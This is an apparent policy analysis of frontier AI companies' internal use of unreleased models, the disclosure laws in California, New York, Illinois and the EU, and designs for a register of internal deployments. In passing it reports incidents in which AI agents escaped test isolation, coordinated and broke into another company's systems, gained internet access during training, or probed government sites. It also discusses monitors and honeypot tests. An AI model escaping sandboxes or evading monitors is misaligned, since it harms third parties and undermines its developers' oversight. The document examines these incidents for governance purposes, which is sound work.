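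The first two steps are still well supported. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The evidence for the third step is weaker. Companies have held models back, but the reason they gave was safety, not competition. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

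When a company delays a model's release out of caution, its staff may still use the model, so the delay can lengthen the time in which only insiders see what the model does.

Companies also have a good argument for starting with internal use. OpenAI believes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it is better to discover the remaining problems among a few closely monitored users. A model is also easier to withdraw from some employees than from millions of customers, and employees are less likely to want to misuse it. These reasons support using a model internally first, but they don't explain why the public should have to wait to hear about it.

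In 2025 Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on whether companies applied weaker safeguards internally than externally. OpenAI has since given a partial answer, saying that it configures its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons the same way for staff as for the public.

### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. In the system card, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that an early version had become available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

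Anthropic also disclosed that it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. The system card and a separate risk report covered the model's behaviour inside the company as well as in formal tests.

An exact start date is unusual, and without it the six weeks could not be calculated. But Anthropic published this information only after the period was over, so in March nobody outside the company could have asked whether one day was long enough to review a model that would then work on the company's own systems. The date is also for an early version of the model, so what staff received in February was not exactly the model Anthropic described in April.

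Anthropic has continued to publish risk reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to one from August 2026, which is redacted, so readers at least know that some information was withheld.

### OpenAI's interruptions

OpenAI stopped work on unreleased models several times in 2026. One was the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture, which the public had known about since OpenAI announced the result in about May. On 20 July the company disclosed that limited use by staff had revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It had suspended access, written new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a model's whole course of action. Staff had regained limited access several weeks before the disclosure.

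A more serious incident happened in early July, when OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. This was testing rather than internal deployment, but it supports Stix and colleagues' concern because a model never meant for customers harmed another company.

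On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI added two independent barriers before resuming.

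Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, gave a different account at the time, reporting that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after a disclosure on 25 September about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. The two accounts differ by five days and suggest different causes. OpenAI may have paused training in stages, or it may have waited to announce the pause. Either way, readers in September would probably have connected the pause with the agents' behavior on government websites.

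OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its system also pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. The automatic pause is probably the more useful change, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started investigating, and carrying out an order faster would have saved little time.

### A review before staff use

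In November, OpenAI described a process in which a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Before employees use a new model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as attempts to get around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' programming sessions to measure how the new model tends to behave. Once employees have the model, OpenAI monitors all of its activity, looking especially for confidential data leaving the company. Employees who use OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, normally must also use a checker that refers potentially risky actions back to them.

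The new review is broader than an earlier commitment because it applies before staff use even if a model is below "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development if a model reached Critical, whatever the company's release plans. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, so that requirement would now apply to them.

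The main weakness is that OpenAI reviews itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Outside parties test the most capable models before public release, but by then staff may have been using them for weeks.

Outside assessors working inside the company could help with this. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were starting to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. These assessors can learn things that a company would not publish, but how much the public benefits depends on how freely they can report problems.

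OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration. The proposed requirement covers training, so a company could meet it without publishing anything about what its staff do with the model.

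### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it internally for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a first small step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait is an experiment, and Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it may become longer.

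The timing matters because Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But the rule is narrow. Employees can apparently use a new model for other work during the 14 days, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

The 14-day promise also does not require disclosure. If the 14 days had started when Mythos Preview first went to staff on 24 February, they would have ended on 10 March, and Anthropic could then have used the model for capabilities research for four weeks before announcing it. To check whether the company keeps its promise, an outsider would need to know when training ended and when such research began.

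It is uncertain how much the wait slows progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for the industry, would delay it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. For example, if a company finished a new model every 70 days, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers with the older one for a fifth of the time. The exact figures depend heavily on the forecasting model, but the reason for expecting a modest effect is convincing.

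Anthropic has taken other measures that apply whatever the model is used for. Fortune (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the industry's pauses but told Fortune that pacing had to be "predictable" and "verifiable" rather than ad hoc. Disclosure has arguably been ad hoc too, since it has mostly followed particular launches and incidents.

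### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The other large American developers have said less. On 29 November 2026, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. This suggests that the company uses its models to build better ones, but an outsider cannot tell which models it used or when it started. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind did extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach certain capability levels.

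Meta's main disclosure came in early August 2026, when it revealed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured a test (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The disclosure gave some information about how the model behaved in a test, but not whether Meta's employees were already using it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not appear to have published anything comparable about internal use.

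### What the public learns, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough for a closer comparison.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public learn that an unreleased model exists? | Sometimes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after at least six weeks of internal use | Sometimes, through a mathematical result, a delayed release or an incident |
| When did internal use begin? | Disclosed afterwards for Mythos Preview | No exact date for the long-running model |
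| What do staff use it for? | Mostly general descriptions | General descriptions and a few named research projects |
| What safeguards apply? | Alignment review, restricted internet traffic, 14-day wait | Reviews between stages, monitoring, automatic pauses |

Both companies disclose more about safeguards than about particular deployments. This is almost the reverse of the public algorithm registers, where nearly every entry names a system but few explain how anyone oversees it. One likely reason is that describing safeguards makes a company look responsible, and one description can cover all its models. Disclosing when staff received a new model, by contrast, could help competitors work out how far ahead the company is.

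Many of the important facts came out late.

| What happened in 2026 | When | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff received an early version of Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April |
| OpenAI suspended and restored staff access to its long-running model | Before 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Early July | July, with a report on 26 August |
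| OpenAI's pause began | 20 September | About 25 September |

These delays may not be typical, because they come from cases that the companies eventually described. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. If that number is right, the episodes in the table are a small part of the total. The public might also never have heard about a model that staff used for months without incident and that the company replaced without releasing.

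## Laws that require reports on internal use of frontier models

Since 1 January 2026, large AI developers have had to report to California on the risks of using their own frontier models internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice covers some internal use in a different way.

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and has since amended it. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws share a core template and have closely matching definitions and thresholds.

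| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above $10^{26}$ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Much the same | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What they report about internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | A general safety framework, and serious incidents |
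| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The European Commission's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months | Regularly | When the framework changes or an incident happens |
| What is public | Safety framework, reports on released models | Safety framework, reports on released models | Safety framework, yearly incident totals | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
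| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU code, but the AI Act binds them either way, and the fines are for breaching the Act.

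### Which models and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers must report on internal use, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The computing threshold is precise, but it may cover the wrong models. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. A model trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations is outside the law, however much its developer relies on it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

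*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no registration requirement, so California has to work out for itself which developers should be reporting.

The law also defines "deploy" narrowly. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. It must then publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments. Giving a model to thousands of employees doesn't count as deployment, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a transparency report.

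For internal use, the reporting duty concerns only catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight
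- evade the control of its developer or user

This covers the scheming system that Stix and colleagues worried about, if the possible harm is large enough. It does not obviously cover their other main worry, that a company could gain great power from its internal models before governments noticed.

### The summaries of internal-use risk

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so that depends largely on the developer's own "frontier AI framework". The developer must publish this framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company with a demanding framework may therefore have to report more to the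 state than a company with a vague one.

The summaries have no required fields either, so a developer need not give a model's name, the date staff received it, the number of users, or the systems it can reach. Many summaries may include these facts anyway, since risks are hard to assess without them. But a summary that left them all out would apparently still comply, and in a public register these would be structural omissions.

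The default is one summary every three months. A developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and the law does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the choice. Even on the default schedule, a company could file on 31 March, give staff a new model the next day, connect it to the company's code in May and replace it in mid-June, before the next summary is due. The six weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement would also fit between two filings.

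The public cannot read the summaries. They are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Yet Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, presented the bill as a requirement for public disclosure, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the assessments could contain information that threatens public safety.

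That is a fair reason to withhold a description of how a model evaded a monitor, but a weaker one for withholding the number of summaries received or the names of the companies that sent them.

The law also does little to make officials use the summaries. Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest that officials may pass the summaries to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but the clause they cite covers only incident reports and reports from employees. Cal OES might find another legal basis for sharing a summary, although a cautious official would hesitate because of the need-to-know rule.

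A developer that fails to send a summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be the stronger deterrent because it does not seem limited to public statements, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue.

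### What is known about the first year

The public can learn very little about these filings. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers submit their summaries, but does not give the number of filings or the developers' names. Cal OES does not appear to have published either elsewhere. A developer on the default schedule should have filed about three times by early December 2026, but an outsider cannot tell whether any developer did, or whether some chose to file once a year.

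The public doesn't know how many companies have filed or how many should have, so it can't calculate coverage. Even the early American AI inventories were better in this respect, since auditors could at least see which agencies had published nothing.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

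### Incidents and employees as other sources

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, so officials could learn from the reports about deployments that the summaries describe only vaguely.

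But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if someone is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

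*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded that OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet the threshold. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' hacking skills. It says the agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and coordinated the attack.

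The state's reading is probably correct, because nobody was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Under that reading, an unreleased model can break out of its developer's systems and into another company's without triggering a mandatory report.

Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer outside this group who works with an unreleased model every day, and notices that a summary must be wrong, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California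 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for SB 53's protections.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York asks for the same kind of confidential summaries but also requires developers to register. Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and it must renew the statement every two years. Kwon and Casper say this gives regulators a baseline list of the developers they oversee, though not of the models those developers use internally.

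This would solve one of California's problems, because officials with a list of companies can see which ones have failed to send a summary and ask why. But the New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer might argue that the law doesn't cover a model used only by its staff in San Francisco, even if the company has registered because of its other models.

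Illinois also requires the summaries, which go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

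Illinois also requires an independent audit, which no other state does. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, this duty starts in January 2028. Wilson Sonsini says the auditors will assess compliance with the law. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

An auditor checking compliance should be able to compare a summary with the assessment behind it, which would be better than accepting the summary as written. But the audit can only test what the law requires, and the law does not appear to require a complete list of internal models. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed all its procedures even if nobody had recorded which models its staff were using the week of the audit.

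### How the EU code reaches internal use

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company "places on the market". At first sight, that excludes a model the company keeps to itself. Kwon and Casper, following a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, argue that many internal models are covered anyway, in three steps:

1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
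2. Staff rarely use a bare model. They use a system that connects the model to tools, data and computing infrastructure.
3. An explanatory paragraph of the Act, Recital 97, treats a developer's model as placed on the market once the developer has built it into such a system and put that system into service.

The Act's exemption for scientific research probably does not defeat this argument, because Kwon and Casper do not think the exemption should cover speeding up the development of commercial products.

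The argument is plausible but untested. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. A developer could also run its internal models entirely outside the EU and deny that it had put anything into service there.

For models within its scope, the code's safety and security chapter imposes stricter duties than the American laws. Signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must update their detailed Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains new tools or more computing power to run on. They must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. However, each company defines its own risk tiers and judges whether a change is material, so a series of small upgrades could make a model much more capable without any one of them triggering an update.

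The Model Report would be the most useful document for an official interested in internal use, since it describes a particular model and its test results. Kwon and Casper say that developers must submit it only when they place a model on the market, so for purely internal models regulators mainly receive the general framework. But they also argue that, under Recital 97, internal use can count as placing a model on the market, in which case it should trigger the Model Report too. The Commission could settle the question by stating which reading it will enforce.

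### Three gaps, and whether anyone has closed them

Kwon and Casper's comparison, published in January 2026, also covers a federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper found three gaps in all the regimes they examined.

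| Gap | What Kwon and Casper found | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | It is uncertain when internal work becomes a regulated use | Mostly unchanged |
| Assessments at fixed points | Internal models can change every day between reports | Unchanged, though California officials have proposed testing at every stage |
| Regulators know too little | Officials cannot find out independently which models exist or check what companies tell them | Registration in two states from 2027, audits in Illinois from 2028 |

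Their main example on scope is that SB 53 and RAISE refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. This ambiguity matters less in SB 53 than they suggest. SB 53 uses the word in listing what a developer's framework must describe, including how the developer reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use. The duty to send summaries applies to risk from any internal use, extensive or not. A company therefore can't avoid the summaries just by calling its use limited, although it could decide that limited use did not need an assessment.

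The problem of fixed assessments is harder to solve by redrafting. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can retrain it, connect it to other models or split it into several variants whenever that is useful. Staff may gradually move from trying it out to depending on it, with no single deployment date. Monthly summaries would capture more of these changes but would still miss whatever happened between summaries.

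The third gap is that a regulator usually needs a reason to ask a company about a model, and a purely internal model provides none, because customers do not complain about it and outside researchers cannot test it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. New York's registration rule partly closes the gap by identifying the companies, but officials must still ask each company which models it has.

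### How California could check what companies report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report argues that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. It also calls for stronger capacity to evaluate models and better information on serious incidents.

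SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It does not give Cal OES an express right to see the assessment behind a summary or to inspect a developer's systems. For now, officials could still compare the documents they have to check whether a developer assessed everything it promised to in its framework, and whether a publicly released model appeared in a summary before its release. A mismatch wouldn't prove a violation, but it would give officials a specific question to ask the developer.

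People with the right expertise are starting to join Cal OES, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, which competes with the state for such staff.

California has also begun to build an AI auditing industry through two newly signed laws, described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, although California does not yet have a register of the frontier models they might audit.

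The same announcement, from 18 November 2026, recommends going much further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit AI that designs its own successors and require transparency about automated AI research, one of the most important internal uses of frontier models. The proposals come from a review that Newsom ordered in September. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

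### Sharing reports between states

From 2027, three states will hold confidential reports about many of the same companies. Narayan proposes that the states share these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not need new legislation. Using that platform makes some sense because New York's reports go to its financial regulator.

Sharing the summaries would let officials compare what a company tells each state. If New York received a summary describing a risk that the California version left out, officials could ask about the difference. Sharing would also help a state with few AI specialists borrow expertise from another. But more copies would create more opportunities for a leak, and the summaries could be valuable to competitors or foreign intelligence services. California would also have to decide whether its need-to-know rule allows the exchange.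 If it does, officials still couldn't treat three summaries based on the same internal assessment as independent evidence.

### The case against more state laws

According to the Governor of California, Washington has mostly taken a voluntary approach to AI safety. A company that abandons a voluntary commitment may not be breaking any law.

A uniform federal rule would have clear advantages over a growing set of state rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If all three states receive quarterly summaries, a developer will send 12 a year about the same models. A fourth state with the same requirement would add four more and probably learn nothing new. In practice, developers will also have to meet the shortest incident deadline, so California's 15 days will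 matter only for incidents that the other states don't cover. Ziosi warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, which could happen if states copy an untested reporting system from one another.

The objection is persuasive against more state laws that copy existing ones, but less so against laws that try something different. New York's registration and Illinois's audits each address a weakness that California left open. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois has a similar arrangement that extends to risk mitigation and audits. A binding federal law could make much of the state paperwork unnecessary, but voluntary commitments are unlikely to count as equivalent.

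### What an official could look up

No regime requires a list that would show an official which unreleased models a particular company's staff are currently using.

In California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, an official would get an answer fastest by telephoning the company. In California, the official could read the company's latest summary, but it might be three or more months old and might not name a model. From 2027, a New York official will also have the company's registration, which will confirm that it is a frontier developer. An Illinois official will have similar documents and, from 2028, audit results. In Brussels, the official could read the company's safety framework and any reports of serious incidents, and perhaps a Model Report if the Commission adopts the broader reading of the Act.

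According to the official digest printed with SB 53, California law already requires the Department of Technology to compile an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses, develops or buys, including systems it has only proposed.

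## How a register of internal deployments could work

Nobody has built a register of internal deployments, but researchers have proposed most of its parts. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register models with abilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers could ask for proof of registration.

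*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed design. Developers would register models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, and some smaller ones in dangerous fields, before public release. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier but decided against it because early information would be less reliable and companies would have to file for models they never released. They accepted that a model can cause harm before release, and thought governments should eventually track models during development too.

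This design would not cover the models that matter most here. Its main sanction wouldn't work for them either, because it relies on business customers refusing to use unregistered models, and an internal model has no customers. Kwon and Casper mention the alternative of restricting a company's public releases until it shows that its internal use complies.

Two proposals from 2026 deal directly with internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions include how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

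*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to internal-use risk reports, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In such a report, a developer sets out the risks of its internal deployments and the safeguards on them. The guide covers both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. For each, the developer gives evidence on means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of a model's motive might come from a "honeypot" test, which presents the model with what looks like an unobserved chance to act against its developer. Evidence of opportunity includes how much model-written code goes into use without human review.

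| Proposal | When the developer files | What officials would not learn about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Before deployment or use | Who uses the model, and for what |
| McKernon and colleagues | Before public release, then twice a year | Anything about models that stay internal |
| Charnock and colleagues | After a significant change, or every 90 days | How many deployments there are and how long each lasts |
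| Delaney and colleagues | Within 14 days if the safety case fails, and quarterly | Much about models other than the riskiest |

A register should ask for the number and duration of deployments, because officials need a count to calculate coverage and dates to detect late filing. Both are also easy to provide. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for them but gave those questions lower priority, which makes sense for a risk report, where safeguards matter more.

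In Washington, too, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### What one entry describes

An entry could describe a model, a checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) or a use. American agencies register uses, and the Department of Energy listed the same word processor three times. A frontier developer that registered every use of a general-purpose model could produce thousands of entries. Registering every checkpoint would be almost as bad, since most are never used.

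One entry per model is more manageable, but "model" is a loose term. GPT-3 was originally eight models ranging in size over three orders of magnitude, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty that could now be called GPT-3. They would let similar models share an entry as a "family", which the developer would describe mainly through its most capable member. They would also require all members of a family to meet the same security requirements, to stop companies from putting every model in one family.

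Grouping models into families works less well inside a company. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Such a version can be the same size as the other models in its family and have nearly the same training, yet be far more useful to an employee planning an attack.

Each entry should probably cover one model, with a dated line for each version that staff receive and each new kind of work they give it. Each model would have a persistent identifier. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report on only the riskiest of several similar models and explain why its argument covers the rest. That is a sensible way to shorten a risk report, but the register should still list the other models in a line or two each.

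### What triggers an entry

British departments decide which of their tools are in scope, and American agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact. AI companies would have the same freedom if they had to register a system only once it was "deployed", because they could call almost anything a test. OpenAI, for instance, classed its 10,000 mathematical agents as research.

Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger that don't depend on the label. A functional trigger depends on what the model does, such as work the company relies on, or on whether it can access sensitive systems. It targets the right models, but officials have to trust the company's description. A mechanical trigger might be a threshold for the total computing power used to run the model. Officials can check that more easily, but it can capture heavily used models that pose little risk and miss risky ones that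 are used less.

A register could use both conditions and require an entry as soon as either applies. A company that described 10,000 working agents as an experiment would still have to register them because they would reach the computing limit. Officials could add up the computing power across all versions of a model so that the company couldn't stay under the limit by dividing the work among near-identical ones.

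The functional trigger also has to specify whether released models count. Charnock and colleagues include them if they perform "privileged tasks", which shape the company's research or core infrastructure. Examples are generating training data and evaluating other models. Delaney and colleagues include a system only if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, perhaps because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards.

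Suppose a company connects a released model to its training cluster without changing the model. This deployment is clearly in scope under the first definition but may not be under the second, because the three examples in the guide's scope test do not include wider access. The first definition is better for a register, since a released model that controls a training cluster can do things that customers' copies cannot.

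### How soon an official finds out

Suppose staff use a model for six weeks, starting on a random date, before the company replaces it. If the company reports every 13 weeks, the chance that a report falls within those six weeks is 6/13. The chance that the model has gone before the next report is

$$1 - \frac{6}{13} \approx 54\%.$$

With yearly reports it is $1 - 6/52$, or about 88%.

| Filing rule | Chance that the six weeks end first | Average wait after first use |
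|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 88% | 26 weeks |
| Twice a year | 77% | 13 weeks |
| Quarterly | 54% | 6.5 weeks |
| Within 14 days of first use | 0% | At most 2 weeks |

A later report may still mention the model, but by then officials can no longer ask for better safeguards on it. Even when a quarterly report arrives in time, part of the six weeks has passed. Averaged over all start dates, quarterly reporting leaves officials 1.4 of the six weeks to act, while a 14-day deadline leaves at least four. This average assumes random start dates, which is generous to quarterly reporting because a company that wanted to avoid notice could start a deployment the day after filing.

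Quarterly reports would have worked for GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before launch, long enough to appear in two reports. Delaney and colleagues think these periods of internal use have since become shorter. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and a report on 31 March 2026 would have included it a week before that announcement. If the six weeks had started on 1 April, they would have ended on 13 May, well before a report on 30 June. If reports were due within 14 days of the start of internal use, Anthropic would have filed by 10 March in the actual case and by 15 April in the hypothetical one.

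### Keeping an entry current

McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly updates because they would put constant pressure on companies and add little information. They propose that developers check their entries twice a year and make a complete new submission when a version exceeds the most capable one in its family by, for example, 20% in size, training compute or data.

A company could get around this rule if officials compared each version only with the one before it. Five successive increases of 15% double a model's size ($1.15^5 \approx 2.01$), and none of them reaches 20%. Comparing each version with the last complete submission would solve this, because the second increase would bring the total to 32%. But a company can give a model new permissions without changing its size or training, so no percentage rule based on those measures would cover that change.

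Delaney and colleagues tie updates to the safety case instead. If the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new argument that the model is safe to use. Adding a single tool would not normally count as an increase. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues would also require a report on any new privileged use, even if the developer thinks its existing safety case covers it. But they worry that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports.

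Separating the log from the risk analysis would make the register easier to keep up to date. An engineer can record a new version, a new permission or a larger group of users in a few minutes. The company would rewrite its risk report only when the safety case changed. It would add new lines to the log rather than replace old ones, so readers would not lose earlier answers the way readers of the American inventory did. Each entry would also have a "last checked" date.

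### Who reads it

Hadfield and colleagues would show the technical details only to government. McKernon and colleagues would add a public search page for checking whether a particular model had been registered. This page would be useful to customers, but for an internal model it would help only people who already knew its name.

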